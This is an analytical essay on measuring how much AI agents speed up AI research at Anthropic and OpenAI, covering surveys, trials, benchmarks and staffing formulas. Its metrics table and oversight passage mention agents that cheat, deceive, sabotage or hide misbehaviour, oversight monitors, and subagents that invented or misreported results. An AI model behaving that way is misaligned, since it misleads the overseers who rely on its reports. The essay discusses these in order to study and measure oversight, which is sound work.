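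Anthropic also uses a model to judge whether a session succeeded, meaning that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such session, an engineer told Claude little more than that a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two to three days.

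The 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% because the companies sort tasks differently and apply different standards of success. Both figures also depend on what staff choose to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which can keep the success rate flat even as the agents become far more useful. A session can also look like a success because the engineer didn't notice a mistake and so didn't correct it.

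Anthropic's September 2026 index covers work done with or without an agent. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude then rated each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

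Claude "led" about 26% of the work (level 4) by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and people still made the decisions for most of it.

An increase from 1% to 26% in six months may look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to level 4. Claude may also overestimate or underestimate its own share of the work. Anthropic could check this by having engineers rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Even a perfectly accurate index would show only how staff and agents divide the work, not how much more work they do.

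### Speed and value

Staff can estimate how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By the autumn, users of the company's most capable internal model put the multiple at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express, which cites informal polls and interviews that METR drew on. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

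Such answers depend on whether people have speed or value in mind. Suppose a researcher used AI last week to analyse an experiment, build an interactive dashboard for her data and tidy up some old code. Without AI, these tasks would have taken her 40, 60 and 20 hours. She did 120 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, so she was three times as fast. But without AI, she would have spent the week on the analysis alone. If her manager values the analysis at ten points, the dashboard at four and the tidying at one, AI made her week 1.5 times as valuable, at 15 points instead of 10.

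Anthropic gives an example of work that staff took on because it needed much less labour with AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but if Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on them, they were worth less to the company than that much of an engineer's time.

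Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. Respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three wordings METR used. On one wording, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

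One question, a version of the copies test, asked respondents how many people like them, but without AI, it would take to replace them. Another asked how long they would have needed to do equally valuable work alone. METR expected higher answers to the first question because several people have to coordinate. The answers weren't clearly higher, which suggests that many people gave a general impression instead of working through the question.

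The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before.

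Company surveys can be much smaller. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees when it decided in February that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small number of respondents, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers.

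### Randomised trials

METR's employees had good reason to be cautious. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task and timed the work. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but Kwa reports that it had made them about 20% slower.

The gap of about 40 percentage points shows that skilled people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The trial also shows that counting lines of code can mislead. If a task took 20% longer with AI but produced 1.83 times as many lines, developers wrote about 50% more lines per hour, and a company that counted only lines would have recorded a large gain even though developers completed fewer tasks in the same time.

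The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers had little experience with AI tools and the models were several generations older than those of late 2026. We also can't subtract 40 points from every later survey, because the size of the error probably depends on the tools, the people and the question. Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments, but METR notes that most of the experiments are from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later and covered much better models.

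METR began a second trial in late 2025 and ran into problems that Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so the remaining sample probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task had taken. If someone starts three agents at nine and checks all the results at eleven, there is no obvious way to divide the two hours among the three tasks.

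These problems get worse as agents improve. Work without AI takes longer by comparison, so the group without it costs more to run. Researchers can avoid this by letting everybody use AI and comparing a newer model with an older one, as METR did in its fine-tuning pilot. A series of such trials could measure the gain from each generation to the next, but without an accurate starting point it wouldn't give the total gain over working without AI.

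A trial's result also depends on which tasks the organiser chooses. Choosing tasks that people would have done before AI leaves out the new kinds of work that AI makes worthwhile. If the tasks instead come from what people now do with AI, the gain will look too large, because some of them will be work that nobody would have done by hand, such as building certain dashboards.

### Finished results

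An AI laboratory ultimately produces better models, and their scores can show whether it is improving them faster than before. METR (2026) describes this as a lagging measure, because nobody can observe a gain until it appears in a model. If an agent improves a training method in June, the improvement may not affect any score until the autumn.

METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far. The reviewers used an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. According to the Indian Express, the models improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The reviewers also looked at staffing and training data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

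*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and models may improve faster at these than at other tasks.

Factors other than AI could also raise the rate, but METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the rate is 1.9 times what it was, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

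Anthropic has now been measured in enough ways to compare the results:

| Measure | Date | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Spring 2026 | 8x | Anthropic |
| Share of research work that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
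| Output as estimated by staff | March 2026 | 4x | Anthropic's poll |
| Output as estimated by users of the best internal model | Autumn 2026 | 12x | Staff polls and interviews cited by METR |
| Researcher output inferred from code | Spring 2026 | About 2.5x | Kwa, from Anthropic's count |
| Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | October 2026 | 1.9x | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The 12x and 1.9x figures could both be roughly right. The staff's estimate concerns their own work with the newest model, whose effects on later models haven't appeared yet, and faster researchers don't always speed up a company's progress by the same amount. But someone who heard only the 12x figure might conclude that Anthropic could dismiss eleven in twelve of its researchers, and nothing else in the table supports that conclusion.

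### Which figures outsiders can check

OpenAI is the only source for all of its figures. Fortune (2026) reported the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays but took it from OpenAI's post, so the article isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic is likewise the only source for its code share, its eightfold increase in code, its poll and its index. Kwa's calculation is independent, but it starts from Anthropic's count, so an error in that count would make his result wrong too.

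METR's review has a better claim to independence because its staff saw internal data and reached their own conclusions. However, readers can't check all of their reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

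*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on voluntary and patchy releases. Companies can choose which measures to publish and when. Even if no company lies, the overall picture can be too favourable or too alarming if they publish only the measures that changed.

### A measurement plan

A laboratory could build its own plan from the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Several concern oversight, because a laboratory could raise its output by letting agents do work that nobody checks.

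| Metric | What the laboratory records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research benchmarks | Agents' scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Real projects are messier |
| 2. Comparisons with people | Results of agents, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Expensive, and depends on who takes part |
| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its checks catch | Doesn't show whether agents would try this unprompted |
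| 4. Tests of misaligned behaviour | How often agents cheat, deceive or sabotage in a test | Models may recognise the test |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Has many causes besides AI |
| 6. Staff survey | Uses of AI and estimated gains, by kind of task | People misjudge their own gains |
| 7. AI in major decisions | Whether AI supplied options, analysis or the recommendation | Staff may play down its role |
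| 8. Use of time | Hours spent on each activity, including checking agents | Misses thinking done away from a screen |
| 9. Defects | Share of agents' outputs with faults, by level of review | Some faults appear years later or never |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Agents' attempts to sabotage real work or hide misbehaviour | Successful attempts may leave no trace |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and how far their performance varies | Also depends on money and the labour market |
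| 12. Use of computing power | How much goes to each research activity | Shifts for reasons other than automation |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Changes with the price of processors |
| 14. Permission list | What agents may do, and with whose approval | Doesn't show how often they do it |

The invented laboratory with 500 staff could start by measuring how they spend their time, which would help to interpret most of its other data. Software could sort what researchers do on their screens into ordinary research, such as writing code or analysing results, and work with agents, such as instructing them and checking their output. The laboratory could use the time spent on agents to calculate the review share, which is the time people spend instructing, checking and correcting an agent on a task, divided by the time a person would have needed to do the task.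 If an engineer spends 20 minutes explaining a six-hour task, 50 minutes checking the result and 20 minutes correcting it, the review share is 25%. Staff may object to the monitoring, so the laboratory might publish only team averages and delete the rest of the data.

Time saved is worth little if faults increase. Every quarter, the laboratory could draw a random sample of code changes, data analyses and monitoring logs, note how carefully someone had reviewed each one, and record any faults that turned up later. The sample should include work done by people, for comparison. In a related retrospective study, Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Finding faults in a data analysis is harder, because experts may disagree about what counts as a fault.

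Anthropic has also released data on oversight. IT之家 reports that its systems examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. These numbers don't measure how many harmful actions both systems missed. To measure that, the laboratory would need the third metric, in which it tells an agent to sabotage an experiment and checks whether anything catches it.

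The survey should ask about value, and METR recommends asking managers, who have to decide whether AI is worth its cost. For major decisions, the laboratory could add a short form to the approval it already requires for a large training run, asking whether AI proposed the run, analysed the evidence or wrote the recommendation. Computing power is easy to track, but the laboratory should also record other changes that could affect how it is used. For example, processor use shifted in August because OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, not because of automation. In the week after the restrictions, the processors assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17%.

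Finally, the laboratory should count the improvements it adopts, as it did before, and try to find out how many are due to agents. Half of its teams, chosen at random, could get each new model three months before the rest. In a normal quarter, each half would adopt about 25 improvements. If the new model doubled that to 50, the laboratory would almost certainly notice. If the model raised it by a fifth, to 30, the laboratory probably wouldn't, because chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about seven. It would need to run the comparison for more than two years before the expected difference was twice the typical random one, and by then the model would be long out of date. This is a good reason to measure time, faults and value as well, even though none of them is the output the laboratory cares about.

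## Calculating the output multiplier that replacement requires

A laboratory that knows how much more its people produce with agents can calculate how many of them it could do without. Suppose it has N people who each produce q, so its total output is Nq. If it removes a share r of them, (1 − r)N people remain. To keep the total the same, each of them has to produce m times as much as before:

m × (1 − r)N × q = N × q

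N and q cancel out, which leaves

m = 1/(1 − r)

| Share of staff removed | People left out of 1,000 | Multiplier they need |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2x |
| 80% | 200 | 5x |
| 90% | 100 | 10x |
| 99% | 10 | 100x |

Going from 80% to 90% removes only 100 more people but doubles what each remaining person has to produce. So someone who says agents could replace "most" of the staff could mean a multiplier of just over 2x or one of 100x.

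The formula treats the people who leave as average producers. If the 200 who stay had produced half of the output, they would only need a multiplier of 2x. The formula also assumes that people are as productive at their former colleagues' work as at their own, but an engineer who is five times as fast on code she knows may be no faster at negotiating with suppliers. The multiplier also depends on how much output the laboratory wants to keep. If its staff already produce twice as much as they did before agents, a fifth of them would need to produce 10x their pre-agent output, not 5x, to maintain today's total. Finally, the formula leaves out limits set by computing power.

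### The work that agents don't take

Suppose agents can do 80% of an engineer's work. Of her 40-hour week, they take 32 hours and leave her eight. If they work ten times as fast as she does, those 32 hours shrink to 3.2, so the whole week's work takes 11.2 hours and her multiplier is about 3.6x. In general, if agents take a share f of the work and do it s times as fast, the work takes (1 − f) + f/s of the time it used to, and

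m = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

When f is 0.8, agents that are 100 times as fast give a multiplier of 4.8x. Infinitely fast agents would give 5x, because the engineer would still need her eight hours. Agents that are 50 times as fast would have to take about 92% of the work to give 10x.

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program gets if only part of it can run on several processors at once. The same thing has happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. Suppose an engineer used to spend five hours a week reviewing her colleagues' code. If they now write eight times as much and she reads it just as carefully, reviewing takes her entire 40-hour week. Anthropic's staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

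Amdahl's law can underestimate the gain if the laboratory is free to change what it works on. Suppose two equally valuable lines of research each take up half of the staff's time, and agents make the first 30 times as fast but don't help with the second. If the laboratory keeps the same mix of projects, the multiplier is only 1.9x. If it drops the second line and moves everyone to the first, the multiplier could approach 30x until the best ideas there ran out. This only works if one line of research can substitute for the other. Writing more code, for example, can't substitute for checking whether the laboratory's models are safe.

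### Three minutes of review per hour

In this version of Amdahl's law, the engineer waits while the agents work. In practice she can do something else, so their running time costs her nothing. Her own time spent instructing, checking and correcting them does cost her something, which the review share v measures. Replacing f/s with f × v gives

m = 1/((1 − f) + f × v)

If agents take 90% of the work and the review share is 10%, the engineer spends 10% of her old hours on her own tasks and 9% reviewing the agents' work. Her output multiplier is 1/0.19, or about 5.3x.

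| Share of work agents take | 25% review share | 10% review share | 5% review share | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5x | 3.6x | 4.2x | 5x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 5.3x | 6.9x | 10x |
| 95% | 3.5x | 6.9x | 10.3x | 20x |
| 99% | 3.9x | 9.2x | 16.8x | 100x |

With a review share of 25%, the multiplier stays below 4x however much work the agents take. If they take 95% of the work, reaching 10x requires a review share of about 5%, or roughly three minutes of review for every hour of work replaced.

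Three minutes is very little if the agents often fail. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an analysis of success rates inside two companies, estimates that agents achieve an 80% success rate on real tasks only when the tasks would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. For a 16-minute task, a review share of 5% gives the engineer 48 seconds to explain the task, check the result and deal with any failure. But if one task in five fails and she redoes it herself, the redoing alone takes an average of 3.2 minutes per task.

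If the agent succeeds with probability p and a person redoes every failure from scratch, the review share rises from v to v + (1 − p). OpenAI reports that its agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models. If v is 5%, the review share rises to 26%, 70% and 80% respectively. These shares are probably too high, since a failed attempt may need only a hint or a small correction. However, some successes may also need correction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to fix.

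Longer tasks allow more time for checking. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test in which Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.7 build a software package that would take people between 2 and 17 weeks. A review share of 5% would allow 4 hours of checking if the package would take people two weeks, and 34 hours if it would take them 17. That may be enough if the package comes with good automatic tests, but probably not if an engineer has to read all the code.

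### What the published estimates would allow

Turning the staffing formula around gives the share of staff that a given multiplier would make unnecessary, r = 1 − 1/m.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier | Staff an organisation could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median gain in value | 1.4x | 29% |
| METR's survey, highest median gain in value | 2x | 50% |
| Anthropic's poll of research staff | 4x | 75% |

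These percentages follow only if the estimates are right and would still hold after the staff left. The respondents all judged their own output while colleagues were still there to answer questions, fix the cluster and review their code.

We can also check the 4x estimate against other data from Anthropic. A person at 4x does her old work in a quarter of the time, so agents must do at least 75% of it even if she checks nothing. If they do 90%, she has ten minutes to review each hour of work they replace. In August, five months after the poll, Anthropic's own index showed Claude leading only about 26% of the work. If staff saved time only on that work, and it took up 26% of their hours, the multiplier could not exceed 1.35x. At 4x, most of the saving would have to come from tasks that Claude does under close direction, which itself takes staff time. Staff may have saved that much, but the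 small share of work that Claude led is a reason to suspect that their estimate was too high.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered the informal polls behind Anthropic's later figure of 12x very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

OpenAI came closer to asking about replacement when it asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, the multiplier is 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power. Both trades were hypothetical, and three months is short enough for a team to rely on old projects.

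Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another, more favourable poll at OpenAI, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is close to the comparison behind the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a mid-career engineer would double a researcher's output, the answers imply a multiplier above 2x. But an engineer who needs instructions may add much less than that, and a researcher who prefers the model to one more colleague may not want to lose the colleagues she has.

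OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents run, so it can't be used as an output multiplier. If one researcher and 3.1 agents did the work of 4.1 people, the company could remove 76% of its researchers, but that assumes each agent-workday replaces one day of human work. In Epoch AI's software test, Claude ran for 14 hours, or 1.75 agent-workdays, and replaced between 10 and 85 days of human work, which is between 6 and 49 days per agent-workday.

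By October, agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI has not claimed that its researchers' output grew by the same factor.

### One hundred people doing the work of 10,000

Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people still set the direction and judge the results. In this scenario, companies with 100 people could do the work of organisations with 10,000 or even 100,000. That would require an output multiplier of 100x or 1,000x.

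At 100x, each person would have 24 minutes for what used to be a week's work, including her own tasks and checking the agents' work. If agents took 99.5% of the work, she would have about 18 seconds to review each hour of human work they replaced. At 1,000x, she would have 2.4 minutes for a week's work.

Anthropic also writes that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people set all of the direction and agents did the rest without any review, the multiplier would be about 11x if the people's share were 9% and 100x if it were 1%. A multiplier of 1,000x would require a share of 0.1%.

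The scenario could still come true if people learned to direct more work with each decision. A research lead who used to choose one experiment might approve a plan for a thousand. She would spend the same time on direction while output grew, so direction's share of the work would fall well below 1%. But one bad choice would waste a thousand experiments, so she might want to think longer about each decision.

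Anthropic thinks current trends are leading towards this scenario, though it warns that bottlenecks could limit the pace. Its smaller claim is that today's models increasingly let a company of 100 people do the work of one with 1,000. Even that requires a 10x output multiplier, far more than the 4x its own researchers reported in March.

### A laboratory with 1,000 staff

A laboratory needs to apply the formula to each kind of work separately, because agents are much better at some kinds than at others. The following example is again invented, and uses fairly optimistic figures for agents. A laboratory's 1,000 people work a total of 40,000 hours a week. Its director wants to keep 100 of them, who would work a total of 4,000 hours a week.

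| Kind of work | Hours a week before agents | Share agents take | Review share | Human hours still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and decisions | 2,000 | 20% | 50% | 1,800 |
| Code and infrastructure | 16,000 | 95% | 10% | 2,320 |
| Running experiments | 8,000 | 95% | 5% | 780 |
| Analysis | 8,000 | 90% | 15% | 1,880 |
| Communication | 6,000 | 80% | 10% | 1,680 |
| Total | 40,000 | 88% | About 10% | 8,460 |

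The multiplier is 40,000/8,460, or about 4.7x, so the laboratory needs 212 people. It could do without 788 of its staff, which is most of them, but not the 900 its director had in mind. If it kept only 100, they would have less than half the hours the work requires.

Planning has grown from 5% to 21% of the staff's time. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and limit further progress. The director's plan would still fail if nobody had to instruct, check or correct agents. That work takes 3,660 of the 8,460 hours, and the other 4,800 are people's own work, enough for 120 full-time jobs.

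The laboratory also has to pay for the agents. METR valued human work on the NanoGPT speedrun at $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a year of 250 eight-hour days. At that rate, the original staff cost $300 million a year, and the laboratory saves about $236 million by keeping only 212 of them. People at leading AI companies may cost considerably more.

In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of model time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If the 212 people each used as much as the median researcher every working day, the yearly bill would be $127 million, and the laboratory would save a lot of money overall. If they each used as much as the researcher at the 90th percentile, the bill would be $1.2 billion, four times the original payroll.

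However, nobody knows whether $2,400 a day would buy enough work. The agents have to replace 35,200 hours a week, or 1.76 million hours in a working year of 50 weeks. For the laboratory to break even, each of those hours can cost at most $134 in model fees. The available evidence gives very different prices:

| Basis for the price | Cost per hour of work replaced | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's software test, assuming the package would take a person two weeks | About $3 | $5.5 million |
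| Median use at OpenAI, if it makes a researcher 4x as productive | $100 | $176 million |
| Median use at OpenAI, if it makes a researcher 1.67x as productive | $450 | $792 million |

The first price is $251 in model fees divided by 80 hours. It is for one successful project, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The other two come from dividing $2,400 by the hours of work the agents add to an eight-hour day. They add 24 hours' worth at 4x, but only 5.3 at 1.67x, the figure implied by the question about headcount.

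At $450 an hour, agents cost three times as much as the people they replace. That is within the factor of five that Anthropic allows in its threshold for full substitution, but a laboratory that switched to them would lose money unless their speed was worth the extra cost. A developer that runs its own models pays less than list price, though it gives up what it could have earned by selling that capacity to customers.

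Any such bill goes out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. After three more doublings, the $127 million bill would be about $1 billion, which the laboratory could afford only if it got a lot more work for the money.

### How much one person can delegate

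The review share in these calculations stays the same no matter how many agents a person supervises. Sceptics object that there is a limit to how much senior people can delegate. Explaining a task to someone who lacks the background can take longer than doing it, and a lead who spends all day checking other people's results may lose the close contact with experiments that made her judgement good.

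Her hours also limit how many agents she can supervise. If each agent works at human speed and needs a review share of 10%, reviewing the work of ten agents takes all her time. If the agents work ten times as fast, reviewing the work of just one does. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 agents running at once at their daily peak, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A researcher who kept 16 agents running all day would have at most half an hour a day for each.

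Employees at the companies describe the same difficulty. OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents still lack research judgement and produce "AI slop", which someone has to review closely before using it at a larger scale. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The main reply is that agents could do most of the reviewing. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its codebase before they are merged. In a study of the company's past incidents, Claude found bugs that some of Anthropic's best engineers had missed. But the study only covered bugs that had caused incidents, so it doesn't show how many mistakes Claude would miss if people stopped reviewing. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent caught every result that its subagents had invented or misreported, but many rounds of AI review did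 not turn a bad paper into a good one.

Instructions can also take less time per hour of work as scale increases. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to explain each hour of work and three minutes to check it, a review share of 13%. If one explanation serves ten agents with similar tasks, explaining takes half a minute per hour of work, and the review share falls to about 6%. This helps a laboratory that runs many similar experiments more than one whose problems are all different.

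A laboratory could combine both kinds of review. Suppose agents check 1,000 pieces of work of equal size and pass 800. People check the other 200 thoroughly, at a review share of 25%, so the average review share across all 1,000 is 5%. If agents do 95% of the work, the multiplier is just over 10x.

If 50 of the 1,000 pieces have serious faults and the reviewing agents flag 40 of them, the agents miss the other ten. The laboratory will find this out only if people also check some of the work that the agents passed. If people checked 80 of those 800 pieces just as thoroughly, the multiplier would fall to about 8.6x, and they would find only one of the ten faults on average.

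## Why more research labour may not bring proportionate progress

The director of the laboratory with 1,000 staff wanted the same output from fewer people. She could instead keep everyone and use agents to get ten times as much research work done. The laboratory would probably not progress ten times as fast, because researchers also need processors for their experiments, and some experiments take weeks no matter how much labour is available.

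Replacing staff doesn't by itself speed up research. If 800 people leave and agents do the same work, the laboratory has no more labour than before. But agents could instead add the work of 9,000 more people while everyone stays. The increase in the laboratory's rate of progress would then depend on how well labour can substitute for computing power.

### Ten times the labour, the same processors

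Economists often describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a L^q + (1 − a) K^q)^(1/q)

Y is research output, L is research labour (by people or agents) and K is the computing power available for research. All three are measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with computing power. How easily labour and computing power can replace each other is measured by q = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

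Suppose labour rises tenfold, computing power stays the same and a is 0.5:

- At an elasticity of 0.5, q is −1, and Y = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8.
- At an elasticity of 1, q is 0 and we can't calculate 1/q. But as q approaches 0, the formula approaches L^a × K^(1 − a), which gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2.
- At an elasticity of 2, q is 0.5, and Y = (0.5 × 10^0.5 + 0.5)^2, or about 4.3.

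| Labour | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.46x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 30x |
| Unlimited | 2x | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2x if only labour increases. With computing power (K) fixed at 1, the formula is Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5). Adding labour (L) shrinks 0.5/L towards zero, but the other 0.5 stays, so output (Y) stays below 2. A laboratory with ten times the labour would gain more from processors, since doubling its computing power would raise output from 1.8x to 3.3x.

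The three columns hardly differ when labour only doubles. A laboratory could therefore see similar gains from its first agents whatever the elasticity, and learn very little from them about the effect of a hundredfold increase.

The weight a also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 and sets a, the exponent on labour, at 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending in US data. Ten times the labour would then give five times the output. AI companies spend much more of their money on processors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, ten times the labour would give only 2.2 times the output.

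### Estimating the elasticity from companies' choices

No experiment has randomly varied a laboratory's staff and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power can easily replace staff, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. In the model, σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power.

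Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and computing power, which means the two are good substitutes. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, the estimated elasticity between labour and such experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra staff produce nothing unless they also get more experiments.

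The estimates conflict because computation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. When computation is treated as the input, companies bought much more of it as its price fell, which is what we would expect if it could replace labour. When experiments are treated as the input, a growing share of companies' spending went to them as their price rose faster than wages, which we would expect if labour could not replace them.

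With a = 0.5, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the output on the first estimate, but no increase if the elasticity is zero. Which is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can reliably tell from a small model whether sparse attention will work in a big one, they can test many ideas with little compute. Otherwise, they have to wait for a large block of processors.

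Neither estimate is robust. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as similar, although an estimate below 1 puts a ceiling on output. That ceiling would hardly matter, because with a at 0.5 it is more than 300 times the original output. Ten times the labour would still give about 2.9 times the output.

The data are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies adjust that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments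 and only 10% to final training runs. Their paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. The experiment would be cheaper if agents supplied the extra labour. A company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

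OpenAI's poll comes close to such a question. It asked how much headcount or computing power respondents would give up to keep their agents, and the median answers were 40% and 30%. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, and either loss would reduce output equally, then a, the exponent on labour, is about 0.41 and the agents raise a team's output by about 23%. The headcount answer alone implied a multiplier of 1.7x, but that applies to the team's labour rather than its output.

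### More copies, faster workers and better workers

"Ten times the labour" could mean ten times as many workers, workers ten times as fast, or workers who produce ten times as much because they make better decisions. These have different effects even if computing power stays the same.

Suppose a researcher spends eight days planning each experiment and analysing the last one, and the experiment itself runs for two days. In 30 days she can run three experiments, each based on the result of the one before. Ten such researchers can run 30 experiments, but still only three in a row. A researcher who works ten times as fast needs 0.8 days for her part, so she can run ten in a row. She can't run more than 15 in a row however fast she works, because each experiment takes two days.

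Ten researchers would also use ten times as many processors as one, and the fast researcher would use more than three times as many. A researcher with better judgement might learn more without needing more time or processors. If she can learn from one experiment what others would learn from four, she gets four times as much from the same processors.

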